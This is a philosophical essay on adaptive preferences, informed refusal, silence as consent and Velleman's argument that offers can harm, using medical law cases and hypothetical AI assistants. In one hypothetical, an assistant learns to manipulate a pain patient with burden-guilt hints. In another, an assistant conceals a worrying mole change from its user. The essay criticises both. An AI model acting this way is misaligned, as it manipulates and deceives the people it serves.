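People who know nothing about a way of life can use the idea of adaptation to dismiss those who live it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who wrote about disability and adaptive preferences in 2009, thinks this happens to disabled people. As Begon explains Barnes's objection to Nussbaum, if bodily health is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, a physically disabled person seems to lack something essential. If she says she is flourishing with her disability, her preference is wrong by definition, and the people drawing up the list may ignore her.

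The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains why Barnes thinks this begs the question. Philosophers disagree about whether disability makes people worse off, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence. Critics who reject that testimony because they think disability makes people worse off are assuming the answer. They need independent evidence that the testimony is unreliable.

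According to the encyclopedia, most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect. But a 2023 review by Avram Hiller found that in most studies, disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate theirs, and much lower for certain disabilities. This gap does not fit the idea that disabled people just talk themselves into contentment, since people who did that would have little reason to report it.

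"Adaptation" can mean that a newly disabled person gets used to discomfort or lowers her goals, but it can also mean that she learns new skills, which are a real gain. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralyzed and could not swallow solid food. She ran a therapy practice, made art with her mouth, petted her cat with her chin and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. Unlike the fox, she could point to things she did, which other people could check, and not just to how satisfied she felt.

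According to the encyclopedia, the right test, whatever it is, should be the same for disability as for other big changes, such as moving abroad or having a child. Parents who say they would never go back to being childless rarely have to prove they are not deceiving themselves.

### Two people who decline relief from pain

Helen and Rosa have both had severe back pain for fifteen years. Each woman's assistant offers her a free place in a clinic's program that noticeably reduces pain for about half its patients. Both reply, "No thanks, I'm used to it."

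Helen is a potter. In the early years she saw several good doctors, got what relief they could offer and then rearranged her life. She works in short stretches and teaches from a high stool, and her friends come to the studio because traveling hurts. The program would take up her mornings for three months, and she would rather spend that time making pots.

Rosa cleans offices. When she first reported her back pain, one doctor told her she was anxious and another suspected she wanted drugs. Her employer cut her hours when she asked for lighter work. She stopped mentioning the pain, and now she says everyone's back hurts.

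On the accounts so far, Helen's refusal looks like the result of character planning, and Rosa's looks adaptive. But "I'm used to it" establishes very little in either case, because a person can be used to something, and even content with it, without preferring it. Enoch mentions research on people with permanent colostomies. They report being happier than they had expected, and happier than patients whose colostomies are temporary, but they would still rather not have one.

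A few questions would help to tell the two women apart:

- Would you go if you knew that the clinic would take you seriously? If Rosa says yes, she wants relief and doubts that she will get it. Her doubt rests on experience, unlike the fox's belief about the grapes. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues for separating the different states that people call adaptive preferences, and here the difference is practical. Evidence about the clinic could change Rosa's expectation, but it would do little if she had stopped wanting relief.
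- Would you want your daughter to go if she had the same pain? Khader thinks that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to want what is good for them only in *some* respects. Rosa might drive her daughter to the clinic that afternoon, which would show that she values relief and makes an exception of herself. Helen might send her daughter too, but she can explain why. Her daughter has not spent fifteen years building a life that works with the pain.
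- What happened when you asked for help before? Helen's answer would be dull. Rosa's would reveal the kind of injustice that Enoch has in mind.
- Does your reason survive hearing where it came from? Helen already says that she took up teaching because of her back. Suppose someone points out to Rosa that she began saying "everybody's back hurts" in the month when her employer cut her hours. If the thought then loses its hold on her, it was covert in Colburn's sense.

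These questions cannot settle everything. Helen might be like the fox, praising the studio because she could not bear to think about the career she lost. If so, she would sincerely deny it, because on Colburn's account the influence works only while she is unaware of it. An outsider also cannot measure how much of Rosa's reluctance comes from her doctors and how much from a temperament she would have had anyway. And nobody can ask a Helen who never had back pain which life is better.

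Enoch allows that people can later make a preference formed in despair their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway. Suppose doctors had dismissed Helen too, and she had given up on medicine in despair before she found pottery. She could have made that preference her own at any point in the fifteen years, and there might have been no outward sign of it.

Khader's third condition suggests letting Rosa try the program for a month, which would probably teach her more than any conversation. But if she then said she was glad she went, a skeptic could reply that people adapt to good conditions as well as bad ones. The same objection applies to the women in Andhra Pradesh. Their later judgment still deserves more weight than their earlier contentment, because they had lived both ways when they made it.

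### When the offers change the person

Suppose that Rosa's assistant repeats its offer every week, and in the fortieth week she says yes. Her preference may not have changed. If there is a 3% chance each week that she will accept because of a passing mood or a wish to stop the messages, the chance of at least one yes in forty weeks is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, about 70%. An assistant that keeps asking until the answer is yes will eventually get that answer from most people like her.

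Or the messages may have given her good reasons to change her mind, perhaps by answering her fear of being disbelieved and putting her in touch with another cleaner who had been through the program. Nussbaum quotes a vegetable vendor from a women's organization in India that makes educational videos. The vendor says that when poor women see other poor women working in health care, they become confident that they can learn to do it too. If every such influence were suspect, nobody could recover from deprivation with other people's help.

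In a more troubling version, the assistant has learned by trial and error that Rosa responds to hints that she is becoming a burden on her daughter. It adds more of these hints to its messages, and she comes to feel that she really wants treatment. Colburn discusses a similar case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. People who find out about the frames may discover other reasons to want ice cream or disown the desire. If they still sincerely regard the desire as their own once they know, the frames can no longer be the whole explanation for it.

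Philosophers who judge preferences by their content would worry less about Rosa's acceptance. In a passage that Begon quotes, Nussbaum says that a habitual preference for going without a central good should not count in social choice, but an equally habitual preference for having it should. Enoch disagrees, and thinks that if someone uses unjust means to replace a bad preference with a good one, the new preference still lacks autonomy. Enoch's view is more convincing as an account of what Rosa wants. If her refusals are doubtful because her doctors taught her to expect nothing, her acceptance is not reliable just because it is better for her health.

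An acceptance is not necessarily as suspect as a refusal, though. That depends on how the assistant brought it about. Colburn's test, which applies to acceptances too, is whether Rosa would still want to go if she learned which messages she had received and why. She could even ask the assistant to keep pressing her, using whatever methods work. Colburn notes that someone who fails to change their own wants might decide to put themselves in the hands of an expert in covert methods. Rosa would then have decided for herself to have such methods used on her, even though they would be hidden from her.

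An assistant can also make a person less likely to want help. Suppose it treats each refusal as Rosa's preference and stops mentioning her back after the third one. She hears less about what medicine can do, expects less and asks for less, and the assistant takes her silence as confirmation. Or it might keep offering programs she cannot afford, which teaches her again that such things are for other people. Enoch imagines a version of the fable in which the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily get them, but Aesop moves them out of reach for the sake of the story. If Rosa is entitled to treatment, an assistant that helped lower her hopes is in much the same position as Aesop, and its maker could not fairly cite her refusals as evidence that she never wanted relief.

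## What a person must know and do for a refusal to count

Helen and Rosa had both lived with back pain for fifteen years, so they knew what would happen if they turned down the program. Rena Truman, a mother of two in California, may not have known what a Pap smear was for. The test checks cells from the cervix for cancer or its early signs. Truman's family doctor, Claude Thomas, testified that he had recommended it repeatedly, but she never had it. She died of cervical cancer in July 1970, at the age of 30. Her children sued him, and in *Truman v. Thomas* (1980) the Supreme Court of California made informed refusal part of the state's law. A refusal is informed when the person knows what is likely to follow from it.

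### The doctor who did not explain

Thomas was Truman's doctor from 1963 to 1969 and at times saw her about once a week. He was sure he had often greeted her with "Rena, you need a pap smear", though his records contained no such advice. He never specifically told her what could happen without the test, because he thought people generally knew. "We are not enforcers, we are advisors," he testified. According to Thomas, she refused at least twice because she could not afford the test. He offered to let her pay later, but she wanted to pay cash. There was also testimony that she sometimes "just didn't feel like it".

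In April 1969, a urologist noticed that a patient's cervix was extremely rough and told her to see a gynecologist as soon as possible. When she did not make an appointment, he made one for her. The gynecologist found a tumor that October, but it was too advanced to remove. Experts testified that a Pap smear at any time between 1964 and 1969 would probably have revealed the cancer in time to save her life.

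The jury cleared Thomas, but the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors that a doctor must give a patient the information she needs to decide about a test, even if she decides against it. The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this was a mistake and reversed the judgment. It held that a jury should have been able to consider whether Thomas's silence was negligent, but it did not itself find him negligent.

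Under the majority's rule, a doctor who recommends a risk-free test has to explain the risks of declining it only if the patient indicates that she will decline. The doctor must then tell her about any risk that a reasonable person would want to know about before deciding. If the test or treatment is risky, the doctor should always explain what could happen without it. Doctors can leave out what people commonly know, but they may have to say more to a patient who they know is unfamiliar with medicine.

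Thomas argued that the danger was too remote to mention. The court replied that although Truman was unlikely to have cervical cancer, the possible harm was death, and this risk was the main reason Thomas had recommended the test.

He also argued that no reasonable patient would reject a doctor's advice without asking questions, so patients who refuse should have to find out the consequences for themselves. *Informed Refusal* (Rider, 1982) reports that a lower court was sympathetic, and that its majority suggested a duty to explain would have arisen if Truman had inquired further. The Supreme Court disagreed, because patients who refuse know as little about medicine as patients who consent, and depend on their doctors just as much. This seems right, since Truman could hardly have asked what would happen if a cancer went undetected unless she already knew that the test was for cancer.

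The court limited when a doctor would have to pay. The children had to show that a prudent person, properly informed, would not have refused the test. Even then, they would lose if the jury concluded that Truman herself would have refused anyway, since the doctor's silence would not have caused her death. (The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 535. Risks of Nontreatment* (2023), lists only the question about a reasonable person.) A patient who would have refused anyway may have no case against her doctor, but her refusal was still not informed, so he cannot say that she knowingly took the risk.

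A patient can also miss a remedy that nobody mentions. Rider describes *Gates v. Jensen*, a 1979 Washington State case in which a doctor measured slightly raised pressure in a woman's eyes and attributed her symptoms to her contact lenses. He never told her that simple, cheap and safe tests could show whether she had glaucoma, which can cause blindness. The court held that he had a duty to tell her because the reading was abnormal. Rider counts this as informed refusal too, but the patient had not refused anything. If Ana's assistant had detected the change in her mole and kept it out of its messages to her, it would be just as wrong to say that she had turned down a dermatologist.

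### The burden of explaining

Justice Clark, writing for the three dissenters, thought the ruling would require doctors to spend "hours if not days" explaining chest examinations, X-rays, urine analyses and "innumerable other procedures" to healthy people. He thought patients would pay for these explanations, and that some would stay away to avoid them. He also thought that anyone who refuses a diagnostic test already knows it is meant to find illness, and that pushing doctors to sell tests aggressively would damage their patients' trust.

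For safe tests, the majority's duty begins only when a patient declines, so this objection is weaker than it would be if doctors had to explain every test to every patient. Even one sentence would have helped Truman a good deal: "This test can find cancer while we can still cure it." California also allows a defense for simple procedures whose dangers people commonly understand to be unlikely. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 552. Affirmative Defense* notes that judges could adapt the defense to refusals.

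In *Informed Dissent*, Friedman (1981) agreed with Clark that the court had stretched a doctrine about consent too far, and proposed a uniform law and "dissent forms" instead. Forms would settle some arguments about who said what, which would have helped in a case where the doctor's records didn't include the conversation. But a signature shows only that a patient received the information, because people often sign forms without reading them, as they do when they click "Agree".

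Explaining the risks of every refusal takes an assistant almost no time, so Clark's worry about doctors' time does not apply to it. But Ana still has to read the explanations. If each one takes her two minutes, reading them for two hundred offers a year would take almost seven hours, and she would probably start skipping them.

### Knowledge and the ability to use it

For a refusal to be informed, the person needs to know roughly how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. "You should get that looked at" conveys neither. Ana needs to know that a changing mole can be a deadly cancer, and that doctors can usually cure it if they find it early. She does not need the survival statistics for each stage of melanoma.

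She also needs to know what the remedy involves, what it costs and how likely it is to work. If she thinks a skin check means surgery, or is wrong about the price, she is turning down something different from what she was offered.

The law mostly concerns what the doctor disclosed, but whether a refusal is informed depends on what the patient knows. A retired oncologist can make an informed refusal even if her doctor tells her nothing, and a perfect explanation doesn't make a patient's refusal informed if she barely speaks the language it was given in.

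Finally, the person must be able to use the information. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, a paper about patients who refuse emergency care before reaching a hospital, lists four parts of this ability, which doctors call decision-making capacity: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning from it and expressing a choice. Appreciation is easy to overlook. Ana might recite the facts about melanoma yet feel certain that it only happens to people who sunbathe.

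### Whether a riskier refusal takes more competence

In an English case about a patient who refused treatment, the court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against this idea. Twenty-two held that patients should need more ability to decide as the risk rises. Another 12 held only that doctors should demand more *evidence* of ability as the risk rises, and 7 endorsed neither view.

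Supporters of a standard that rises with the danger say it balances the risk of letting an incapable patient come to harm against the risk of overruling a capable one. The first mistake becomes worse as the danger grows. They also ask critics where they would set a fixed standard. One high enough for a patient who wants to come off life support would deny many slightly confused people the right to choose between two similar antibiotics, while one low enough for the antibiotics would let some very confused people refuse lifesaving treatment.

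The most common objections to a standard of competence that rises with risk are that it is paternalistic and that it oddly implies a patient can be capable of accepting a treatment but not of refusing it. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, treat accepting and refusing as the same kind of decision, because someone who understands the information relevant to one also understands the information relevant to the other. Critics add that requiring doctors to respect competent patients' refusals protects nobody if doctors can make a patient count as incompetent by rating the risk highly enough.

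*Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study based on interviews with psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing whom an assessor judged to lack the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then clarified that certain foods were less of a choking risk than people had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she had capacity. Other things may have changed in between, but if the new risk estimate changed the judgment, her capacity depended on a fact about the food.

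Keeping the standard fixed and varying the evidence required avoids this problem. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is capable with probability *p*. Following an incapable patient's refusal does harm *H*, and overruling a capable patient does wrong *W*. The doctor should follow the refusal if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *W*). The doctor needs to be more than 50% sure if the harm and the wrong are equally bad, and more than 90% sure if the harm is nine times as bad. When a patient *accepts* a safe treatment, little can go wrong, so hardly any evidence is needed. The doctor can therefore question people who refuse more closely than people who accept, without implying that the same person is capable of accepting but not of refusing.

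This approach can also be paternalistic, since a doctor who thinks only about *H* will demand more certainty than any patient could provide. But *W* also tends to rise with the stakes, because forcing an amputation on a capable person is far worse than forcing a bandage on them. If *H* and *W* both become ten times as large, the doctor needs no more certainty than before.

An adult who runs her own life is almost certainly capable of deciding whether to have a skin check. The more realistic doubts about Ana are whether she knew enough to decide and whether she answered at all.

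### When silence counts

Philosophers have discussed silence mostly in connection with governments, which claim authority over millions of people who never agreed to it. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that anyone who uses any part of a country's territory gives tacit consent to its government, even by lodging there for a week or traveling on the highway.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared this to claiming that a man freely consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean and dying. He also said that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice.

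The Ana who cannot afford the visit is like the passenger on the ship, because her way out is also unacceptable. Hume's other point applies to the Ana who has learned to expect no care. If she does not see an appointment as something she could have, her silence is not an answer to whether she wants one. The Ana who swipes the message away is in a different position, since she could have accepted with one tap, and is more like the passenger before he wakes up.

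Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives an example in which silence *is* consent. The chairman of a company's board proposes to move next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had all shouted "aye". Simmons thinks silence has this force only under five conditions:

- The person is aware of what is happening and knows that it calls for their consent.
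- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy. (It would not be if the board recognized only objections that members made by performing a back handspring.)
- Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for them.

To test whether Ana's silence is a refusal, we can replace "objecting" in the conditions with "accepting", which is what she did not do. Accepting was easy and, for most versions of Ana, would have done her no serious harm, so the last two conditions hold. But if she never read the message, she did not know she had a decision to make. Nobody gave her a deadline either, so even if she had glanced at the message, she could have assumed the offer would still be there next week. An insurer who emphasizes how easily she could have said yes is ignoring the conditions her case does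 not meet.

Voice assistants allow even less time. In 2021, Amazon began letting Alexa users give outside apps access to their personal data by voice. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, reported that Alexa by default timed out and asked again after about eight seconds of silence. They worried mainly about hasty approval. In Amazon's sample conversation, a ride-hailing app asks for the user's name, location and phone number after the user has said where they want to go. Saying no would probably end the conversation and waste that effort, so many people say yes.

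Silence does not give an app permission to use someone's data. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) quotes the European Union's data protection law, which requires "a statement or … a clear affirmative action". This rule protects people when an app wants their data, but when the app offers a remedy, treating silence as a refusal could count against them.

Suppose a smart speaker in Ana's kitchen tells her that her mole has changed and asks whether to book a dermatologist. She is draining pasta and does not answer within eight seconds, so the system records that she declined. She knew that it had asked her something, but eight seconds is not a reasonable time to decide about cancer, and she may not have known about the limit. Seymour and his colleagues suggested removing the limit. But Seymour (2023), in a summary also called *Can You Meaningfully Consent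 in Eight Seconds?*, doubts that changing it would be enough, because the rhythm of spoken conversation makes people feel rushed anyway.

Some philosophers accept a looser test. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, treats tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Even if this test works for governments, which cannot easily ask every citizen, it suits an assistant poorly because the assistant can simply ask Ana again.

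Silence can bind people without being consent. Simmons mentions a view on which people who join a baseball game have to accept the umpire's decisions, just as if they had agreed to, because they are taking part in a shared scheme. The gym member who forgot his shoes may lose them for a similar reason, since a gym that is closing has to be able to clear its lockers. An insurer could argue that it would be fair to hold Ana's silence against her, but it could not just say that she had agreed.

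### Refusing a remedy and permitting a harm

Ana's "no" means that the assistant may not book the visit, and someone may later cite it as proof that she accepted the cancer. She has to know and do much less for her refusal to prevent the visit than for it to show that she accepted the cancer. If a capable patient refuses a needle because of a silly rumor, the nurse can try to correct the rumor but may not go ahead anyway. The court in *Truman* accepted this. Because patients must ultimately decide for themselves, it rejected a second instruction the children wanted, which would have made a doctor liable for failing to perform the test whatever the patient had said. So Thomas could not have tested Truman against her will, however little she knew, but that did not make her refusal a defense for him.

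Justice Clark overlooked this difference when he argued that without an intrusion on the body, there is "no need for consent" and so no need to inform. He was right that a refusal authorizes nothing. For that reason, an uninformed refusal is enough to stop a doctor but is a poor defense for a doctor who didn't inform the patient.

In Simmons's strict sense, consent always concerns other people's actions. Someone who consents gives another person a right to do something that only the consenter was free to do before, and takes on an obligation not to interfere. Ana would give a dermatologist the right to examine her skin by saying yes. If she refuses, everyone's rights stay as they were before the offer. Her refusal is not consent to the melanoma spreading, because only a person can receive permission.

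The same is true when somebody does cause the harm. Suppose a factory leaks solvent into a town's wells and offers every household a free filter. One family declines because the filter would take up half the kitchen. Their refusal gives the factory no more right to poison their water than it had before. Whether it owes them less compensation is a separate question, and the factory cannot settle it by claiming they agreed to the leak.

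An insurer might reply that Ana consented to its refusal to pay. This is at least the right kind of thing to consent to, since it is something the insurer would do. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, which *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* quotes, even an omission can be consent, but only if the person believes it will change what someone else may do or has to do. Ana could have believed this if the message had said that declining would end her cover for skin cancer, but it mentioned only an appointment.

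The hardest case for this distinction is a person who wants the outcome of refusing treatment and says so. Edwin is 84 and his kidneys are failing. He understands that dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, could give him several more years, and that he will probably die within weeks without it. His doctors find him capable and not depressed. He declines dialysis and writes to his family, "I want to die of this, at home, and please don't call an ambulance."

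Edwin's death would be fully voluntary, because he has done more than withhold permission for a machine. He approves of the result and has released his family from their duty to call for help.

But his refusal alone did not do this. Imagine that his neighbor Frances has the same disease and also declines dialysis, telling her doctor, "I'd love to live, but not attached to a machine three days a week." Like Edwin, she knows she will die without it. She accepts death as a consequence of avoiding the machine, but she does not want to die, and she has not asked anyone to stand back if she collapses. Edwin's case is different because of his letter, and people who decline remedies rarely write one.

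Even Edwin's permission has limits. He agreed to die of kidney failure, but he did not agree to be in pain or alone, so a nurse who withheld morphine because he had "chosen this" would be misreading his letter. He can also change his mind, and if he asks for dialysis the following Tuesday, his family should call the hospital.

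## What is lost when a remedy is offered

An offer by definition leaves the old situation open to anyone who declines it, but the philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that it still takes something away. Before a doctor offered Frances dialysis, she had failing kidneys. After she said no, she had also turned down a machine that could keep her alive. Her refusal changed nobody's rights, but her family could now ask her why she was dying.

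### Options that leave a person worse off

Velleman's simplest case is a dinner invitation. On most nights, you are absent from a colleague's dinner without having refused anything. Once the colleague invites you, you can no longer be absent without declining. In Velleman's words, a person who gets a new alternative "can no longer have the status quo without choosing it".

Suppose that staying home uninvited is worth 10 to you, going to the dinner is worth 6, and staying home after turning your colleague down is worth 3. Without the invitation you get 10, but once you're invited, the best you can do is go and get 6. You would be right to accept, and also right to wish the invitation had never come. This is easy to miss if you treat staying home as worth 10 either way, because then you could always decline and be no worse off.

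Velleman took the general idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) showed that having fewer options can help a negotiator. A union leader whose members will never approve a pay cut is in a strong position, since management gains nothing by demanding one. If the members authorize him to offer a cut, management may hold out for it, and he must then choose between the cut and a strike. Whichever he picks, he would have been better off without the authority.

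The philosopher Gerald Dworkin added more cases in a 1982 article, "Is More Choice Better than Less?" In one that Velleman borrows, a night cashier in a convenience store does not want to be able to open the safe, because he knows he would sensibly open it if someone pointed a gun at him, and robbers know this too. Remedies can expose people to similar pressure. If a pill kept truck drivers alert for twenty hours, a dispatcher could start planning twenty-hour shifts, and a driver who never wanted the pill would have to take it or explain why not.

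An offer can also hurt because of what it implies. A teacher who offers a student remedial lessons implies that the student is falling behind. This is useful to hear if it is true and the student did not know it, but if it is false, the student may lose confidence and soon need the lessons. Similarly, an assistant that keeps offering a contented man help with loneliness could make him start to feel lonely.

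Velleman points out that asking people whether they want an offer usually does the same harm as making it. "Would you like me to invite you to dinner?" is about as awkward to refuse as an invitation, and a student who hears "Would you like the option of remedial lessons?" learns just as much as from the offer itself. If Ana's assistant asks, "Do you want to hear about something I noticed on your shoulder?", she knows that it noticed something, and if she says no, she has refused to find out what. Velleman concludes that avoiding the harm sometimes requires withholding an option without asking.

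Asking a general question in advance works better. Suppose the assistant asks Ana, on the day she installs it, what kinds of problems she wants to hear about. She learns nothing about her skin from the question, but she can no longer be uninformed just because nobody asked her. If she leaves out skin problems and later gets melanoma, a relative can point to the setting and say she chose not to be told.

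### From choosing to having to explain

Velleman used these cases to argue against giving patients a legal right to euthanasia. He thought that some people are morally entitled to help in dying, and he did not claim to have weighed every consideration. To isolate the harm of merely having the option, he assumed that patients never make mistakes, so that only people who would benefit from dying would ask to die. Even then, he thought, the right would harm some patients, in three steps:

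1. Once a patient has the option of dying, other people see the patient as choosing to live.
2. People who see someone as choosing a state of affairs hold that person responsible for it.
3. If they hold the person responsible for it, they can ask for a justification.

Most people never have to justify being alive, but a very ill patient who is given the option to die might have to. Company and conversation may be most of what still makes the patient's life worth living, and Velleman thinks that keeping them depends on seeming reasonable to friends and relatives. Some of those relatives may be paying for the patient's care, and he thinks the wider culture is hostile to lives of dependence. The patient may therefore expect that no reason for staying alive will satisfy friends and relatives, even if nobody asks for one. It could then be rational to choose death, although the patient would have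 been best off without the option.

Velleman compares this to a right to duel in a society obsessed with honor. Nobody loses face by not dueling if nobody can duel, but once people can, refusing a challenge looks cowardly, and accepting it may become the sensible thing to do.

He adds that an option can create an obligation. Accepting a favor is much like asking for it, which is why people turn down favors they never requested by saying, "It would be too much to ask." A patient whose death would save the family money might likewise feel obliged to die once the law allowed it.

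The three steps are less automatic than they look. People choose which side of the bed to sleep on, and nobody asks them to defend the choice. Others tend to ask for a justification when a choice burdens them or seems strange to them. Much of the harm in Velleman's argument arises because the patient depends on people who bear the burden of the patient's survival and may not see its point. Velleman's warning is serious for patients in that position, whether or not they would *deserve* any blame.

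Colburn thinks the option of dying is good for Melanie Reid, the paralyzed columnist, because it means she goes on living voluntarily. Velleman sees a burden in the same change. Both could be right, about different people. Reid explained her choice forcefully and well in a national newspaper, but a shy patient with impatient children might dread having to explain the same choice.

### Offers of cure

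The same steps can follow an offer of treatment. Helen's friends have always come to her because of her back, which they accepted as something she couldn't help. Then they hear that she could join the pain program for free, and her staying put looks like a choice. A friend who has just driven for an hour might ask, "Couldn't you at least try it?" Helen has a good answer, but before the offer she didn't need to justify herself.

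Still, Helen has much less at stake than Velleman's patient. If she gives in to her friends, she loses three months of mornings and gets an even chance of noticeably less pain. People pressured into accepting a good remedy are sometimes grateful afterward.

Withholding an offer also does much more harm when the offer is of a cure. Velleman wanted doctors to be free not to mention euthanasia. But the patient in *Gates v. Jensen*, whose doctor never told her about the glaucoma tests, stayed in her old situation entirely by default, and it is hard to see how that benefited her.

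Velleman does not apply his conclusion to treatment. In a revised version of *Against the Right to Die*, he accepts that being able to end one's life by refusing treatment may harm some patients just as much as the option of euthanasia would. But he says society has to tolerate this, because people have a right not to be "drugged, punctured, or irradiated against their wills". That right explains why patients must be able to refuse a remedy, but it does not settle whether someone should offer them every remedy.

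The case for not offering a remedy is strongest when the remedy does little good. Suppose Noor has a birthmark on her cheek that has never bothered her, and her assistant offers to book a laser treatment. Like the remedial lessons, the offer implies that something is wrong with her. If her colleagues know that she could easily have the mark removed, they may also start to see it as something she has decided to keep.

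Imagine that the assistant makes this offer to everyone with such a birthmark. Each person who accepts gains *G*, compared with never having been asked, and each person who declines loses *L*. If a share *s* accepts, the offers do more good than harm in total when *sG* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*, or equivalently when *s* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is only twice the loss, more than a third of people have to accept. If the gain is a thousand times the loss, as it might easily be for a changing mole, one acceptance in a thousand is enough. (The sum ignores the fact that the gains and losses go to different people. Noor gets nothing in return for her colleagues' new opinion of her birthmark.)

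It also matters who knows about the offer. Velleman says the harm often comes from being *seen* to have an option. When you decline a dinner invitation, your host knows and may be hurt. When Ana swipes away a message, no friend has gone to any trouble for her, and nobody else can ask her about the message unless they learn of it. Her insurer or relatives could ask if they can read the assistant's log.

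Keeping individual offers private, or not making them, may not preserve the old situation for long. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a book mainly about genetic enhancement, the political philosopher Michael Sandel described a similar process across a whole society. He thought that as people gain power over their own traits and their children's, they attribute less to chance and more to choice. A coach can blame a basketball player today for being out of position, and might one day blame him for being too short. Parents can now refuse a prenatal test, but they cannot avoid deciding whether to have one. Sandel noted that many parents of children with Down syndrome feel that others blame them. Stith (2011), writing for an association of pro-life academics, similarly argues that being able to refuse abortion or suicide may isolate the person who refuses.

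According to Sandel, people come to seem responsible because a remedy exists and everyone knows about it. If assistants that check moles become common, someone who never installed one will also seem to have made a choice.

Sandel treats this growth of responsibility mostly as a burden, but it can be an improvement. In the 1840s, many women died of infections after giving birth in hospitals, and doctors blamed bad air or bad luck. Once it was clear that doctors spread the disease with their unwashed hands, they became responsible for deaths they had attributed to chance. Mothers benefited greatly from this change, though it was unpleasant for the doctors.

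### Replies to Velleman

Richard Chappell's blog post *Making Suicide an Option* (2009) suggests that Velleman's worry may be moot. People's assumption that others will go on living is so strong that it might persist even with a right to die. Patients who wanted the option could then use it, and the rest would still live by default.

This reply is plausible for euthanasia but weaker for cures, because people do change their expectations when a good remedy becomes common. Before there were glasses, bad eyesight was just something a person had, but now someone who squints at a menu will soon be asked about glasses.

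Chappell also notes that the argument seems to depend on most people rejecting Velleman's values. If everyone agreed with Velleman that a life of dependence can be well worth living, patients would face no hostile questions. And people who think such a patient ought to choose death might not mind if the patient felt pushed toward it. But Chappell partly defends the argument on the grounds that even someone who thinks it would be best for a patient to die willingly can find it terrible when a patient who is not ready to die feels pressured into it.

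That defense also does not work as well for remedies. If Rosa, the office cleaner who stopped mentioning her pain, goes to the clinic only because her daughter keeps asking, and her back improves, her daughter will probably not regret asking.

Symons and Chua (2019), in *'Alive by default'*, examine possible criticisms of Velleman and how a defender might answer them. On their reading, patients who become eligible for euthanasia would have to justify their existence to their peers to seem reasonable. They do not reject the argument, and they conclude that judging the harms of legal euthanasia properly will require more research on such unfair burdens.

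*Do we have too much choice?* gives the most general reply, defending giving people many more options than even well-off citizens of rich countries have now. Extra options are valuable even if nobody can predict which ones people will use, because people's values change, they often don't know in advance what will suit them, and they learn from one another's experiments in living. Dworkin's examples show that an option can leave one person worse off for a while, but not that people would have better lives in a society with fewer options. Similarly, a police officer's occasional wish to suspend the rule of law briefly is not an argument against having it.

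This only partly answers Velleman. It is a good reason not to limit remedies in general. But Velleman claims only that particular options harm particular people, and he would be right about Noor even if people with more options lived better on average.

The article also cites a review of 50 experiments on "choice overload", the idea that people do worse when they have too many options. The average effect was close to zero. But these experiments mostly compare larger and smaller sets of things to buy, such as many or few styles of jeans. Velleman's dinner guest has only two options, so the review is little evidence of whether losing the default hurt the guest.

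A more promising part of the reply separates having choices from what the article calls the *ideology* of choice, which includes the belief that people who fail have only themselves to blame. Someone who favors more options can reject that belief. If Helen's friends stopped thinking that she owed them an explanation, she could have both the offer and her peace. But whoever sends the offer usually can't change what a recipient's friends think, and has to decide whether to send it given what those friends think now.

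### Whether people blame others for what they seem to have chosen

Velleman's second step is a claim about how people react, and he offers no experiments to support it. Savani, Stephens and Markus (2011), in *The Unanticipated Interpersonal and Societal Consequences of Choice*, tested a related idea in five studies by getting people to think about choice. In one task, participants watched a video of someone doing ordinary things in a room. Some pressed a key whenever the person made a choice, and others whenever the person touched an object. In the first three studies, thinking about choice reduced Americans' support for policies that benefit society, such as cutting pollution, and raised it for policies that expand individual rights, such as legalizing drugs. In the last two, it made Americans more likely to blame victims and less sympathetic to disadvantaged people, but it did not reduce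 sympathy among participants in India.

So the idea of choice may make some people less sympathetic, even when an unrelated task prompts it. This fits Velleman's worry, but nobody in these studies had received or refused an offer, so they do not show that turning down a remedy makes a *particular* person seem more blameworthy. Psychologists have also failed to repeat many findings from this period in which a small cue changed people's later judgments. The Indian result suggests that the second step depends on culture, and the first may too. The review *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019) describes research in which everyone received a single option but only some people thought they had a choice.

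Hurricane Katrina provides a less artificial test. In 2005, officials ordered residents of New Orleans to leave before the storm struck, and many stayed. In *Why Did They “Choose” to Stay?*, Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues surveyed 461 observers, who described the people who left as independent and in control, and those who stayed as passive.

The researchers also surveyed 79 survivors. According to *Why do some people ignore evacuation orders?* (Los Angeles Times, 2009), many of those who stayed had little money, but they talked about their ties to their neighbors, their faith in God and caring for others, and did not describe themselves as powerless or passive.

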